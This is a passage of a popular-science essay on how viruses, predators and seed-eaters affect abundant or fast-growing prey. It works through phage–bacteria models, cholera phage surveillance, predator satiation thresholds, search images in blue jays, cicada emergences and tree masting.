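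Viruses can matter much more elsewhere. *Viruses affect picocyanobacterial abundance and biogeography in the North Pacific Ocean* (Carlson, Ribalet and colleagues, 2022) describes a band of water about 550 kilometres wide, between the subtropical and subpolar regions, where these phages were three to ten times as abundant as in the subtropics. In June 2017, phages there had infected up to 9.5 per cent of *Prochlorococcus* cells and 8.9 per cent of *Synechococcus* cells. The team estimated that viruses were killing 10 to 30 per cent of each population per day.

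*Prochlorococcus* became scarce that year in water at nearly 18 °C, although on the earlier cruises it had stayed common until the water cooled to about 12 °C. No single physical or chemical condition that the team checked could explain the difference, though a combination might.

In this case the faster grower did better. Carlson and colleagues estimated that *Prochlorococcus* doubled about every 2.8 days at those temperatures and *Synechococcus* every 1.1 days. Both faced about the same daily risk of being killed by viruses, whereas the kill-the-winner model predicts a higher risk for the faster grower. As a result, viruses would kill 21 to 51 per cent of *Prochlorococcus* cells before they could divide, but only 9 to 31 per cent of *Synechococcus* cells, and *Prochlorococcus* could not replace its losses.

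The studies of SAR11 and *Prochlorococcus* provide evidence against the simplest form of the abundance claim. Viruses may kill enormous numbers of these microbes because their populations are so large, but each cell usually seems to have a fairly low risk of infection. The claim could still be true of individual strains, which these studies did not count separately. The evidence for it is also stronger when a population is growing quickly, as in a bloom or an epidemic.

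### Do phages end cholera epidemics?

Cholera patients shed both the bacterium and its phages, which gives researchers an unusual chance to follow the two for years. Faruque and colleagues (2005) sampled water in Bangladesh for three years, and *Resistance Development to Bacteriophages Occurring during Bacteriophage Therapy* summarises their results. The team was less likely to find a given group of cholera bacteria where the water contained phages that could infect it. Cases rose in seasons when the water contained the bacteria but no phages, and between epidemics it contained only phages. In 73 per cent of the samples that contained both, the bacteria were resistant to the phage found with them.

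Faruque and colleagues proposed that cholera epidemics help to end themselves by increasing the number of phages that kill the bacteria. *Lineage-specific defence systems of pandemic Vibrio cholerae* explains that people swallow phages along with the bacteria, the phages multiply in the gut, and patients return them to the environment in larger numbers. Flooding may later wash the phages away and allow cholera to spread again.

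Several observations fit this account. *Hyperinfectivity in Cholera* notes that seasonal outbreaks in Bangladesh end while many people could still catch the disease, so something must be reducing transmission. Towards the end of an outbreak, more than 90 per cent of patients shed phages, according to *Transmission of Vibrio cholerae Is Antagonized by Lytic Phage*. People who live with a patient are also more likely to catch cholera if that patient carries no phages. A nationwide study in Bangladesh, *Phage predation, disease severity and pathogen genetic diversity in cholera patients* (2024), found that the phage ICP1 suppressed the bacteria to varying degrees and that patients with more ICP1 were less likely to be severely dehydrated.

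None of this proves that phages end epidemics. Phages increase whenever their hosts do, so they would be common late in an outbreak even if it ended for other reasons. *Clinical and environmental wastewater-based bacteriophage surveillance for high-impact diarrheal diseases* found that the bacteria and their phages peaked together in late September, when 37 per cent of stool samples contained the bacteria and 58 per cent contained the phages. This timing is consistent with phages ending the outbreak, because they have to multiply before they can bring their hosts down, but timing alone establishes little. These studies also did not compare cholera bacteria with slower-growing competitors, so they test the claim about abundance but not the claim about growth.

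A recent cholera epidemic is harder to reconcile with the idea that phages end outbreaks. In March and April 2022, one hospital in Dhaka treated more than 42,000 patients. Mathur, Boyd and colleagues had been collecting cholera bacteria and phages from patients since 2019 (*Capturing dynamic phage–pathogen coevolution by clinical surveillance*, 2026). In September 2021 they first found bacteria with a new piece of mobile DNA. It includes a gene that stops the phage ICP1 from assembling its tail. Within nine months, 91 per cent of the cholera bacteria they isolated carried this DNA.

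None of the ICP1 phages the team collected during the outbreak could infect these bacteria. Phages that could infect them appeared only 11 months after the DNA was first detected, some months after the outbreak peaked. Unless the team missed such a phage, something other than ICP1 ended that epidemic.

Phages probably did affect which strain caused it, by killing bacteria that lacked the new defence. ICP1 then overcame the defence by changing the protein that sets its tail length and by acquiring a CRISPR system that cuts up the mobile DNA. Yet in 2023, while these phages were circulating, all 49 isolates from the dominant lineage still carried the defence.

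## Why do some viruses spare a thriving host?

While a temperate phage lies dormant, it multiplies as fast as its host does, so it may gain more by sparing a thriving host than by killing it. Knowles, Silveira and colleagues (2016), in *Lytic to temperate switching of viral communities*, named this idea "piggyback the winner". They proposed that where bacteria are dense and growing fast, more infections become dormant and fewer kill the host. Most virus ecologists had instead believed that this dormancy, called lysogeny, mainly helps phages survive when hosts are scarce.

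### Fewer viruses per microbe

Knowles and colleagues counted viruses and microbes in 223 seawater samples taken just above coral reefs in the Pacific and Atlantic. Damaged reefs often have far more bacteria than healthy ones, because algae spread over them and release organic carbon that bacteria eat. As the number of microbes rose from about 100,000 to more than 6 million per millilitre, the ratio of viruses to microbes fell from about 25 to 2. On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in microbes came with only about a fourfold increase in viruses.

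The pattern also appears outside reefs. The team pooled 22 earlier studies and found that viruses increased less than proportionally with microbes in eight of 11 environments, including soil, lakes and the open ocean. The team also filtered the grazers out of two batches of seawater and let the bacteria multiply for three to five days. The virus-to-microbe ratio did not rise significantly, even though the bacteria became more than ten times as dense as in an older experiment where the ratio had risen steeply.

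None of these counts measures lysogeny. To look for evidence of it, Knowles and colleagues sequenced DNA from virus particles at 24 reefs and searched for genes that temperate phages use to enter and leave a host's genome. These genes made up a larger share where microbes were denser, but the data were very scattered. For the gene that inserts the phage into the genome, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trend included zero. Free particles have also already left their host cells, usually by bursting them. A rise in these genes therefore suggests that more of the free viruses were temperate types, but it doesn't show that more viruses were dormant inside their hosts.

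A more direct method is to add mitomycin C, a chemical that damages DNA and so triggers the lytic cycle in many dormant phages. Knowles and colleagues combined four published data sets of this kind and found no overall relationship between microbial density and the share of cells with dormant phages. This result counts against the older view, but it doesn't support theirs.

### The dispute over the ratio

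Within two months, *Lysis, Lysogeny, and Virus-Microbe Ratios* (Weitz, Beckett and colleagues, 2016) objected that neither the piggyback model nor the reef DNA linked the falling virus-to-microbe ratio to lysogeny. The version published in *Nature* the following year called for measurements inside cells as well as outside them. Knowles and Rohwer (2017) replied in the same issue, but the exchange did not settle the matter.

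The basic kill-the-winner equations show why the virus-to-microbe ratio is hard to interpret. Knowles and colleagues expected lytic phages to produce a higher ratio where microbes were denser, which would be reasonable if the denser reefs held the same bacteria growing faster. But if phages decay twice as fast on one reef as on another, the equations give that reef twice as many bacteria and the same number of phages, so it has half as many viruses per bacterium even without lysogeny.

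*Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics in the Environment*, which Knowles co-wrote in 2025, confirms the problem. It compares two lytic models with the piggyback model, using 10,000 random combinations of growth rates, burst sizes and other traits for each. The ratio of viruses to hosts fell as host density rose in all three models, and the relationship was tighter in the lytic ones.

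Resistance could also explain the pattern. Knowles and colleagues acknowledged that Thingstad's 2014 model, in which well-defended bacteria become common, predicts a similar curve. They argued against this explanation because CRISPR defences were no more common in denser communities. But bacteria can also resist phages by changing their surface, as they did in the chemostat experiments, and a search for CRISPR would not detect that.

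The pattern also appears in other counts, so the argument is about its cause. Alrasheed, Jin and Weitz (2019) note in *Caution in inferring viral strategies from abundance correlations in marine metagenomes* that Wigington and colleagues (2016) also found it in a wider reanalysis of marine counts. But the ratio of viruses to hosts can also fall through arithmetic alone. If the number of viruses is unrelated to the number of hosts, dividing viruses by hosts still gives a smaller result where hosts are common.

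Alrasheed and colleagues found that this probably explained most of the results in a study by Coutinho and others, which had matched particular groups of viruses to their likely hosts. Only 10 of the study's 64 usable data sets showed a statistically significant relationship between the two numbers. In *Reply to* (2019), Coutinho, Silveira and colleagues maintained that viruses that fail to increase with their hosts are probably killing relatively fewer of them. They agreed that lysogeny was not the only possible reason and that they had not measured it. The criticism is weaker against the reef counts, where viruses clearly increased with microbes.

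Some reef biologists still treat a low ratio as a sign of lysogeny. *Viralization as a microbial approach for enhancing coral reef restoration* does so when it compares sites where transplanted corals did well with sites where they did badly.

### A model that delays the killing

The piggyback model changes one term in the standard equations. N is the number of bacteria per millilitre, and K is the carrying capacity, the number the food supply could support. Bacteria grow more slowly as N approaches K. As before, φ is the infection constant. Each infection releases β phages, and free phages disappear at a rate d.

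In these letters, the standard formula for the number of bacteria is

N = d/(βφ)

This leaves out the small correction for the phage that each infection uses up. K does not appear in the formula, so extra food adds no bacteria. The piggyback model multiplies phage production, which is βφN for each free phage, by N/K. Production then balances loss when βφN × N/K = d, which gives

N = √(Kd/(βφ))

The number of bacteria now rises with the square root of the carrying capacity. The table shows an invented example in which β is 50, φ is 2 × 10⁻⁸ millilitres per hour and d is 0.1 per hour. The bacteria can grow at up to 0.2 per hour and lose 0.05 per hour to causes other than phages.

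| Model | K (cells per ml) | Bacteria per ml | Phages per bacterium | New phages per infection | Risk from phages, per cell per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 million | 100,000 | 65 | 50 | 0.13 |
| Standard | 100 million | 100,000 | 75 | 50 | 0.15 |
| Piggyback | 1 million | 320,000 | 14 | 16 | 0.09 |
| Piggyback | 100 million | 3.2 million | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

The formula seems to contradict the hypothesis. In a single population growing towards K, N/K starts small and rises, so phages produce few offspring while bacteria are scarce and control the bacteria only once they are dense. *Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics* describes this as a switch from temperate to lytic infection as density rises, whereas Knowles and colleagues' title describes the reverse.

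The contradiction arises because the formula follows one population as it fills its environment, while the reef samples compare poor environments with rich ones. In the table, a hundredfold rise in the carrying capacity, K, makes the bacteria ten times as dense, but they fill only 3 per cent of that capacity, down from 32 per cent. The denser population has more room to grow, so each cell divides faster and each infection yields fewer phages. The model therefore links lysogeny to fast growth, and high density goes with lysogeny only when it reflects a richer food supply. A crowded population that has nearly stopped growing should suffer more lysis.

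A more serious weakness is that the equations contain no dormant phages. Multiplying by N/K cuts the number of offspring, but the infected cell still dies. In the table, enrichment raises each cell's risk from 0.09 to 0.14 per hour, because the population stays constant only if phages kill the surplus cells. Coutinho and colleagues concede that the model has "no explicit lysogenic component". The model shows that bacteria would become more common if infections produced fewer phages, whatever the reason.

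*Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics* recommends adding nutrients as a better test than counting viruses. When the simulated carrying capacity rose 10,000-fold, typical bacterial numbers rose about a hundredfold in the piggyback model and hardly at all in the lytic models, which also became less stable. Yet this test would not distinguish lysogeny from resistance. In Bohannan and Lenski's chemostats, extra glucose greatly increased total bacteria once some of them could resist T4, a purely lytic phage.

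### When does lysogeny pay?

In *Lytic/Lysogenic Transition as a Life-History Switch*, Roughgarden (2024) makes a simpler argument for piggybacking, without relying on these equations, by comparing how fast a phage multiplies inside a host and outside it. Over one latent period, a bacterium multiplies by a factor R, and so does a dormant phage inside it. A free phage has a probability a of infecting a cell, and each infection yields b new phages, so it leaves ab offspring on average. The phage therefore multiplies faster by killing its host if ab is greater than R, and by lysogeny if ab is smaller.

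In Roughgarden's example, the bacteria double during the 15-minute latent period (R = 2), a free phage has a 0.1 probability of infecting a cell (a), and each burst releases 40 phages (b). A free phage therefore leaves four offspring on average and a dormant one leaves two, so killing the host is the better strategy. Lysogeny becomes better if the probability of infection drops below 0.05. Faster bacterial growth could also favor lysogeny, but the bacteria would have to quadruple in 15 minutes, and *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes just to double. With these numbers, rich food would not be enough unless phages also had trouble infecting new cells or produced small bursts. Roughgarden assumes that richer food hardly changes the burst size, but if fast-growing cells release more phages, the advantage of killing grows too.

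A dormant phage usually protects its host against related phages, so even among dense bacteria, a newly released phage may mostly meet cells that are already immune. Some phages also respond to crowding directly. Coutinho and colleagues cite experiments on a signalling system that shifts infections towards lysogeny when phages encounter hosts often.

Dormant phages are also common in the deep ocean, where bacteria may take a year and a half to double. Roughgarden proposes that free phages do even worse there, perhaps because they meet few hosts in still water. This is plausible, but a rule that can explain lysogeny at both very fast and very slow growth is hard to test without measuring a and b in each place.

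A phage can benefit even more from staying dormant if it carries a gene that helps its host, because the host then multiplies faster and the phage multiplies with it. Roughgarden calls this a "prophage lock" (a prophage is a phage's genes inside the host's genome). *Genomic and ecological attributes of marine bacteriophages encoding bacterial virulence genes* reanalysed 21 of the reef samples and found that phage genes that help bacteria invade animals were more common where microbes were denser.

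Bacterial genomes offer some independent support. *Piggyback-the-Winner in host-associated microbial communities* (Silveira and Rohwer, 2016) cites an analysis of 2,110 genomes in which bacteria that can divide faster had more prophages, and no other trait examined was as closely related to the number of prophages. But many prophages are remnants that can no longer leave the genome, so the number partly reflects old infections.

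### Lysogeny and growth in the Atlantic

Field measurements in *Heterotrophic Prokaryote Host–Virus Dynamics During Spring in the Northeast Atlantic Ocean* (Das, Brussaard and Mojica, 2025) fit neither the old view nor the new one. The samples came from a cruise in the spring of 2011. At 16 stations, the researchers removed most of the free viruses from seawater and measured how quickly new ones appeared, with and without mitomycin C. They used the difference to estimate how many dormant phages the chemical had triggered.

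Among very slow-growing bacteria, virus production from dormant phages rose with growth rate, relative to ordinary lytic production. The two were nearly equal at a growth rate of about 0.1 per day, or one doubling a week. At higher growth rates, the relative contribution of dormant phages fell, so the trend matches piggyback the winner only among slow growers. Das and colleagues suggest that cells with more energy may break down the proteins that keep a phage dormant.

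Their regional averages also fit the hypothesis poorly. Surface bacteria were most numerous in the region with a phytoplankton bloom. Lytic viruses killed an estimated 22 per cent of them per day there, compared with 46 and 57 per cent in the other two regions, as piggyback the winner would predict. But dormant phages were also rarest in the bloom, where mitomycin C revealed them in 2.4 per cent of cells, against 6 to 7 per cent elsewhere. Lysogeny is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lower death rate, unless the chemical missed most of the dormant phages. The estimates have wide margins of error and assume 20 phages per burst in every region.

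### Phages in the gut

The human gut looks like a better place for piggybacking because it is crowded with bacteria and gives them plenty of food. Silveira and Rohwer cite an estimate that up to half of the virus particles there belong to temperate phages. *Bacteriophages playing nice* (Sutcliffe, Reyes and Maurice, 2023) describes lysogenic replication in the gut as stable, which would let phages and hosts persist together without repeated outbreaks.

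A stable host population does not prove lysogeny, however. In Bertola and colleagues' mice, the population of a susceptible strain of *E. coli* held steady for a while even though a phage was killing its cells. Temperate phages in the gut must also leave their hosts fairly often, since they make up so many of the free phage particles there.

Silveira and Rohwer suggest that both lysogeny and lytic infection occur in the mucus that lines the gut. Bacteria are densest and grow fastest in the outer layer, where lysogeny should be advantageous. Phages stick to the thicker mucus below, which would help them infect and kill bacteria that get that far. This could explain why mucus has about four times as many viruses per microbe as its surroundings, when the reef pattern would lead us to expect fewer in such a crowded place. When they proposed this, nobody had measured how lysogeny varied between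 layers.

The evidence that dormant phages, or prophages, can benefit their hosts is stronger in the lung. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* often causes long-lasting infections in people with cystic fibrosis, which thickens the mucus in the lungs. Silveira and Rohwer cite an experiment in which disrupting the prophages of an epidemic strain made the bacteria less competitive.

An enemy that benefits from its host's growth may therefore preserve the host, and the same may apply to opponents who earn money from machines. In bacteria, this can lower diversity instead of raising it. The dormant phage protects its host from related phages, while particles released when a few host cells burst can kill competitors that lack this protection. Knowles and colleagues found slightly fewer types of microbe where density was higher, but density accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation. The phage also tends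 to stay dormant only while its host is healthy.

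## When does being numerous attract predators, and when does it protect?

If a population doubles and its predators kill 50% more individuals than before, more die but each one is safer. If the number of deaths triples, each one is in more danger. Ecologists have measured both outcomes. Much depends on whether predators can increase their killing as fast as their prey multiply. They can kill more by each eating more, by breeding, or by concentrating on the type of prey they meet most often.

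### How much can one predator eat?

A predator's functional response is how the number of prey it kills per day varies with prey density. In the 1950s the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished three forms, partly through experiments in which people picked up discs from a board.

In a type I response, a predator kills prey in proportion to the number present. With N prey and an attack rate a, it kills aN prey per day. With P predators, each prey's risk of being killed is aP per day, however many prey there are. The standard phage equations use this response.

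In a type II response, the predator also needs time to catch, eat and digest each prey. Call this handling time h. A predator that kills F prey a day has a fraction 1 − hF of the day left for searching, so F = aN(1 − hF). Solving for F gives

F = aN / (1 + ahN)

*Habitat Complexity Reduces the Feeding Strength of Freshwater Predators* explains that this curve levels off. A predator never kills more than 1/h prey a day, however common they become, and it kills half that many when the number of prey, N, is 1/(ah). Each prey's risk is aP/(1 + ahN), which falls as N rises.

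In a type III response, a predator kills very few prey while they are rare. It may not have learnt to recognise them, or there may be enough good hiding places for them all. As the prey become more common, kills rise rapidly until handling time limits them. Each prey's risk therefore rises with prey numbers at first, then falls.

Experiments have found such limits in many small predators. In *Effect of prey size and structural complexity on the functional response*, predatory roundworms ate more small prey as the researchers offered more, up to 150. Beyond that, each ate an average of 54 in four hours, however many were offered. That is about 36 per cent of 150 prey, but 18 per cent of 300. *Prey and predator density‐dependent interactions under different water volumes* also found that a predatory freshwater crustacean ate a smaller share of its prey when there were more of them.

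Habitat can change how predation responds to prey density. *Inter-Cohort Cannibalism of Early Benthic Phase Blue King Crabs (Paralithodes platypus)* tested year-old crabs that eat younger ones. On sand, the older crabs showed a type III response and seemed to be full at about seven prey. Among shells, where the younger crabs can hide, the older crabs ate few at any density.

### The escape threshold

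Suppose ten predators hunt a population of prey, and the number of predators stays fixed. A predator that spent a whole day searching would find 1 per cent of the prey (a = 0.01 per day), and each kill takes a predator a tenth of a day (h = 0.1 day). The prey multiply at 5 per cent a day (r = 0.05 per day).

| Prey | Killed per day | Risk to each prey per day | Born per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 5 |
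| 500 | 33 | 6.7% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 67 | 3.3% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 0.9% | 500 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of prey killed rises tenfold, while each individual's risk of being killed falls to a tenth. Below 1,000 prey, predators kill more prey than are born, so the population shrinks. Above 1,000, births outnumber kills and the population grows, which further lowers each individual's risk.

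To find this escape threshold for other values, set births equal to kills:

rN = aPN / (1 + ahN)

Dividing both sides by N and solving gives

N = P/(rh) − 1/(ah)

Here that is 2,000 − 1,000, or 1,000 prey. The threshold exists only if aP is greater than r, which means the predators can kill a very small population faster than it breeds. If aP is less than r, the prey increase from any starting number.

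Doubling the number of predators raises the threshold from 1,000 to 3,000, while doubling their attack rate raises it only to 1,500. Even if the original ten predators searched perfectly, they could not raise it above 2,000, because together they cannot handle more than 100 prey a day. A similar limit would apply to any opponents who can destroy only a limited number of copies of something a day.

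A host population returns to the steady state that phages impose, whether it starts above or below it, but a prey population moves away from the escape threshold. Prey below the threshold decline to extinction, and prey above it increase until only food limits them.

Fast growth also protects the prey here. Prey that multiply at 2.5 per cent a day need 3,000 individuals to escape, while those that multiply at 10 per cent a day can escape from any starting number. A fixed group of satiable predators therefore suppresses slow growers most easily and lets the fastest escape, which is the reverse of kill the winner.

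Type III predators can keep prey numbers low even if the predators don't breed. In the same example, if the attack rate rises with the number of prey, as 0.00002 × N per day, the prey settle at about 290 because each one's risk falls when prey become rarer. The population returns to that level after a rise if it stays below about 1,700. Above that threshold, it escapes the predators' control. A population could therefore stay small for a long time and then outgrow the same predators after one good season.

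It is less certain how often real prey reach such a threshold. *Simple, Universal Rules Predict Trophic Interaction Strengths* argues that predators should become full only near the highest prey densities they are likely to meet. A predator that filled up sooner would miss food when prey were plentiful, and one that filled up later would need a larger gut that it would seldom use. If so, satiation protects prey mainly when they are far more numerous than usual.

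### When predators multiply too

Predators may also become more numerous when prey do, because they can breed faster, survive better or move in. Ecologists call this the numerical response.

Suppose each predator in the example produces one new predator for every 100 prey it eats, and 2 per cent of predators die each day. A predator must then eat two prey a day to replace itself, which requires a prey population of 250. When prey are extremely common, each predator eats almost ten a day, and the predators increase by about 8 per cent a day. The prey can increase by at most 5 per cent a day, so the predators eventually catch up.

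With 10,000 prey and ten predators at the start, these equations give a peak of about 28,000 prey after five weeks. The number of prey falls below 1,000 less than three weeks later, when there are about 500 predators. Like phages, the predators overshoot, increasing until fewer than 250 prey are left. If any prey survive, the cycle can begin again.

This model has a steady state, with 250 prey and about six predators, but it is unstable. Any rise in prey makes each one slightly safer, so their numbers tend to rise further before the predators respond. A limited food supply for the prey can damp the swings, but the American ecologist Michael Rosenzweig showed in 1971 that increasing that supply can bring them back, a result known as the paradox of enrichment.

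If each predator needed 200 prey to leave one offspring, predators could increase by at most 3 per cent a day. Ten predators facing 10,000 prey would fall further behind until something else stopped the prey from increasing. So a breeding enemy is sure to catch up only if it can multiply faster than its prey when food is plentiful.

Predators differ widely in how quickly their numbers rise when food is plentiful. White-footed mice and chipmunks became much more common in south-eastern New York after heavy acorn crops, according to *Response of an Apex Mammalian Predator*. Ecologists usually assume that such an increase comes too late to affect the crop that caused it. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Publication in Ecology* describes an exception, based on 17 years of data on three North American oak species. Acorn-eating weevils could increase within the same year, enough that a large crop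 no longer protected the acorns.

### Predators that look for the common type

Even a fixed number of predators can put a common type at greater risk by concentrating on it. Ecologists call this switching, a form of frequency-dependent predation, in which a type's risk depends on its share of the prey rather than on the number of prey in an area.

Kamil and Bond (2001), in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology*, trace the idea of a "search image" to Luuk Tinbergen, who studied small birds in pine woods. The birds ate fewer of an insect than chance would predict when it was rare, and more when it was common. Tinbergen suggested in 1960 that a bird that finds several insects of one kind in a row forms a search image, which makes the next one easier to spot. But the birds might instead have been returning to places where they had recently fed well.

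To separate these explanations, Pietrewicz and Kamil showed captive blue jays photographs of tree trunks, half of which had a camouflaged moth on them. A jay that pecked at a moth received a piece of mealworm. The jays became better at finding moths when every moth in a series was the same species, but not when two species came in random order. The reward was always the same, so taste could not explain the difference. In later work with digital moths, practice on one type also made jays worse at spotting a different, better-camouflaged type.

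In 1998 Bond and Kamil let six jays hunt a population of 240 digital moths, starting with 80 of each of three types. The computer removed the moths that the jays found and let the survivors reproduce to restore the population to 240 for the next day. Whatever the starting mix, the three types soon settled at the same numbers, with the best camouflaged type the most common. The more common any type became, the more likely the jays were to find each moth of that type.

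The team then introduced new types. The first increased until the jays learnt to look for it, then declined and levelled off. The second was so well camouflaged that only two of the six jays learnt to find it, even after 50 generations. It took over the population, and the other types would have died out if the experimenters had not kept at least five of each. The jays' switching stabilised the population only while every type was reasonably easy to find.

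*Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (Bond and Kamil, 2002) describes an experiment in which jays hunted virtual moths that evolved. A digital chromosome determined each moth's wing pattern, and moths that the jays missed were more likely to reproduce. Four jays hunted 200 moths a generation for 100 generations, and the team repeated the experiment three times from the same starting population. By the end, an index of camouflage had risen by 29 per cent and an index of variety in wing patterns by 95 per cent.

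Two sets of controls make this result convincing. In the first, moths reproduced at random. In the second, the computer favoured camouflaged moths about as strongly as the jays had, but ignored how common each pattern was. All three hunted populations ended up more varied than the second set, and two of the three ended up more varied than the first. Jays were also more likely to miss a well-camouflaged moth if it looked unlike the last one they had found, as expected if they were using a search image.

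These experiments are strong evidence that predators can suppress a type because it is common. They provide little evidence about fast growth, because a moth's success depended almost entirely on whether the jays saw it. They also kept the total number of moths constant and showed each moth to one jay, so being numerous could not protect a moth.

Predator satiation or crowding of prey can reverse the effect. *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* notes that, in some studies with artificial prey, birds took rare forms disproportionately when the prey were densely packed. Visibility also matters. Kamil and Bond describe pigeons that favoured the more common of two grains on a background that hid them, but the rarer one on plain grey.

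### Enemies of common trees

Around 1970, the ecologists Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell independently proposed that specialised enemies keep common trees from taking over a forest. According to the Janzen–Connell hypothesis, the insects and fungi that attack a species gather where it is common, especially around adult trees, and kill its seedlings there, which leaves space for other species. This could help explain how so many tree species coexist in tropical forests. *Limited contributions of plant pathogens to density‐dependent seedling mortality* cites as many as 1,200 in 52 hectares.

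This is close to kill the winner, with trees in place of bacteria. But the hypothesis is about how densely a species grows, so it matches the claim about abundance and does not require the fastest-growing species to suffer most from its enemies.

Field trials have produced mixed results. Malik, Edwards and Freckleton (2023), in *Distance and density dependence in two native Bornean dipterocarp species*, planted seedlings at different distances from adult trees and found that fewer survived near adults of their own species. The hypothesis predicts this, but competition with the adult or among the seedlings could also contribute. The Bornean trial in *Limited contributions of plant pathogens* found that disease explained little of the extra mortality where seedlings were dense.

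The kind of enemy may explain some of the disagreement. *Effects of Seed Predators of Different Body Size on Seed Mortality* cites a meta-analysis of 40 papers on 75 species that found no general Janzen–Connell effect. It also cites a review in which invertebrates behaved as the hypothesis predicts but vertebrates did not. An insect that lives on one tree species has to stay near it, whereas a large mammal can roam the forest and eat many kinds of seed.

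A more recent analysis, *Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities*, used repeated censuses of individual trees at 23 large forest sites. On average, a tree's risk of dying did not depend more strongly on the density of its own species in the tropics than in temperate forests. But this density dependence may still have a greater effect in the tropics on how common each species becomes. The measured effect includes competition within a species as well as enemies, so the analysis only partly supports the idea that enemies make tropical forests diverse.

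Researchers also dispute whether common species suffer more than rare ones. Several studies have found that a given increase in density harms rare species more. *The effect of soil-borne pathogens* suggests that this may reflect the statistical methods, and notes that each species has its own history with its own diseases. The findings need not conflict, because a seedling may face more danger where its own species is dense even if common species are better defended overall. A species that suffers little from crowding is more likely to become common, much as a well-defended bacterium is in the phage models.

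### Cicadas and the advantage of arriving together

Periodical cicadas live underground in eastern North America for 13 or 17 years and then emerge in enormous numbers within a few weeks. They have little defence against birds. Williams, Smith and Stephen (*Emergence of 13‐Yr Periodical Cicadas*, 1993) estimated that just over a million emerged on 16 hectares in Arkansas in 1985, half of them on four consecutive nights.

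When cicadas were scarce, birds ate 15 to 40 per cent of those present, but they ate very little of the population when density exceeded 24,000 per hectare. In June, as the last adults became scarce and birds had young to feed, the death rate from birds rose towards 100 per cent. Over the whole season, birds ate only about 15 per cent of the cicadas, while thunderstorms in a single week killed at least 40 per cent.

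The comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of density from that of the birds' changing needs. *Increased Reproductive Success at High Densities and Predator Satiation For Periodical Cicadas* (Karban, 1982) compared places instead, counting the wings that birds discard to estimate how many cicadas they had eaten. Sites with more birds had more discarded wings, but sites with more cicadas did not. Each cicada was therefore less likely to be eaten by birds where cicadas were more numerous, and birds had not become more numerous at those sites.

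During the 2021 cicada emergence, more than 80 bird species switched to eating cicadas, according to *Periodical cicadas disrupt trophic dynamics through community-level shifts in avian foraging* (2023). The birds ate fewer caterpillars as a result, and both the number of caterpillars and the damage to leaves roughly doubled. Predators can thus concentrate on the most common prey and still pose little danger to each individual. In this case, the switch also protected the rarer caterpillars without reducing the cicadas much.

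Small emergences fare far worse. *Avian Predation Pressure as a Potential Driver of Periodical Cicada Cycle Length* (Koenig and Liebhold, 2013) cites nineteenth-century studies in which birds wiped out small populations of cicadas that people had induced to emerge in the wrong year. This resembles an escape threshold, except that adult cicadas do not multiply during the season and only need enough of them to survive long enough to lay eggs.

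The long wait between emergences may also help protect cicadas. Koenig and Liebhold used 45 years of bird counts to estimate how much 15 bird species could eat, and found that the amount was unusually low in emergence years. Birds were also scarce in nearby places where no cicadas were singing, so the noise probably hadn't driven them away or kept observers from detecting them. Nobody knows how one emergence could affect bird numbers 13 or 17 years later, and the pattern is only a correlation.

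Crowding can protect adult periodical cicadas from birds but leave them with fewer surviving young. Karban (1984), in *Opposite Density Effects of Nymphal and Adult Mortality for Periodical Cicadas*, followed young cicadas for their first two years underground. A larger share died where more had hatched, and these losses outweighed the adults' advantage, so less crowded sites ended up with more two-year-old cicadas per adult.

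### Trees that swamp seed-eaters

Many trees produce few seeds in most years, then every few years produce a huge crop at the same time as their neighbours. Ecologists call this masting. Animals that eat the seeds starve in the poor years, and the few that remain cannot eat all of the next large crop. Masting may have other benefits, such as better pollination when many trees flower together.

*Global patterns in the predator satiation effect of masting* (Zwolak, Celebias and Bogdziewicz, 2022) combined 725 estimates from 48 studies. Seed-eaters generally destroyed a smaller share of larger crops. The effect was strongest when a large crop followed a very poor one, and was weak unless the seed-eaters had first gone hungry. This fits the escape-threshold formula, in which fewer predators and more time spent on each prey both help the prey.

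Insects ate a smaller share of the seeds when crops were large, but crop size did not detectably change the share that vertebrates ate. Birds and mammals can travel to where seeds are plentiful and eat other food in poor years. Zwolak and colleagues had expected vertebrates to show a type III response, but a type II response fitted both groups better. They had only 13 studies of vertebrates, compared with 37 of invertebrates, so they may have missed a weaker effect.

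The timing has broken down among beech trees in the Netherlands. Since the late 2000s, they have produced a small crop almost every year instead of alternating between large crops and none. In *Masting Breakdown in European Beech Reduces Fitness Benefits of Masting*, Jantzen, Burant and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 years of nuts from individual trees and found that the share damaged by animals rose from 6 to 20 per cent over the study. A steady food supply probably let the animals remain numerous.

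One result does not fit the idea that poor crops starve the animals that eat the nuts. In the early decades, large crops that followed poor ones lost a larger share of their nuts. The counts also leave out nuts that animals carried off or ate whole, which could be a serious omission. *Tracking individual seed fate confirms mainly antagonistic interactions* found that rodents ate more than half of the tracked beechnuts every year, and that none survived in years with few nuts per rodent.

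Studies of oaks also show limits to satiation. *Trait‐Mediated Seed Predation and Dispersal Are Regulated by Seed Abundance* reports that rodents in China's Qinling Mountains took acorns more slowly in years with more acorns, but then ate a larger share and stored a smaller one. Bogdziewicz, Espelta and colleagues (2018) found in *Effectiveness of predator satiation in masting oaks* that satiation worked less well where oaks grew close together. A dense stand may produce more acorns in a good year, but it can also sustain more of the insects that specialise in eating them.

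### Newcomers without enemies

A species that arrives in a new region may leave its enemies behind. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* describes the enemy release hypothesis, which holds that introduced plants spread because the specialised insects and diseases of their home range are missing. Over time, the plants may also shift resources from defence to growth. People apply the same reasoning in biological control when they import a plant's old enemies to suppress it.

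The evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* reports that only about half of studies support it, and according to *When the novelty wears off*, there is numerically more evidence against the hypothesis than for it. Introduced plants often have fewer kinds of disease than they do in their native range, but there is little evidence that they suffer less damage than native plants. A few generalist enemies can do as much harm as many specialists, so knowing which enemies are missing does not show how safe a plant is.

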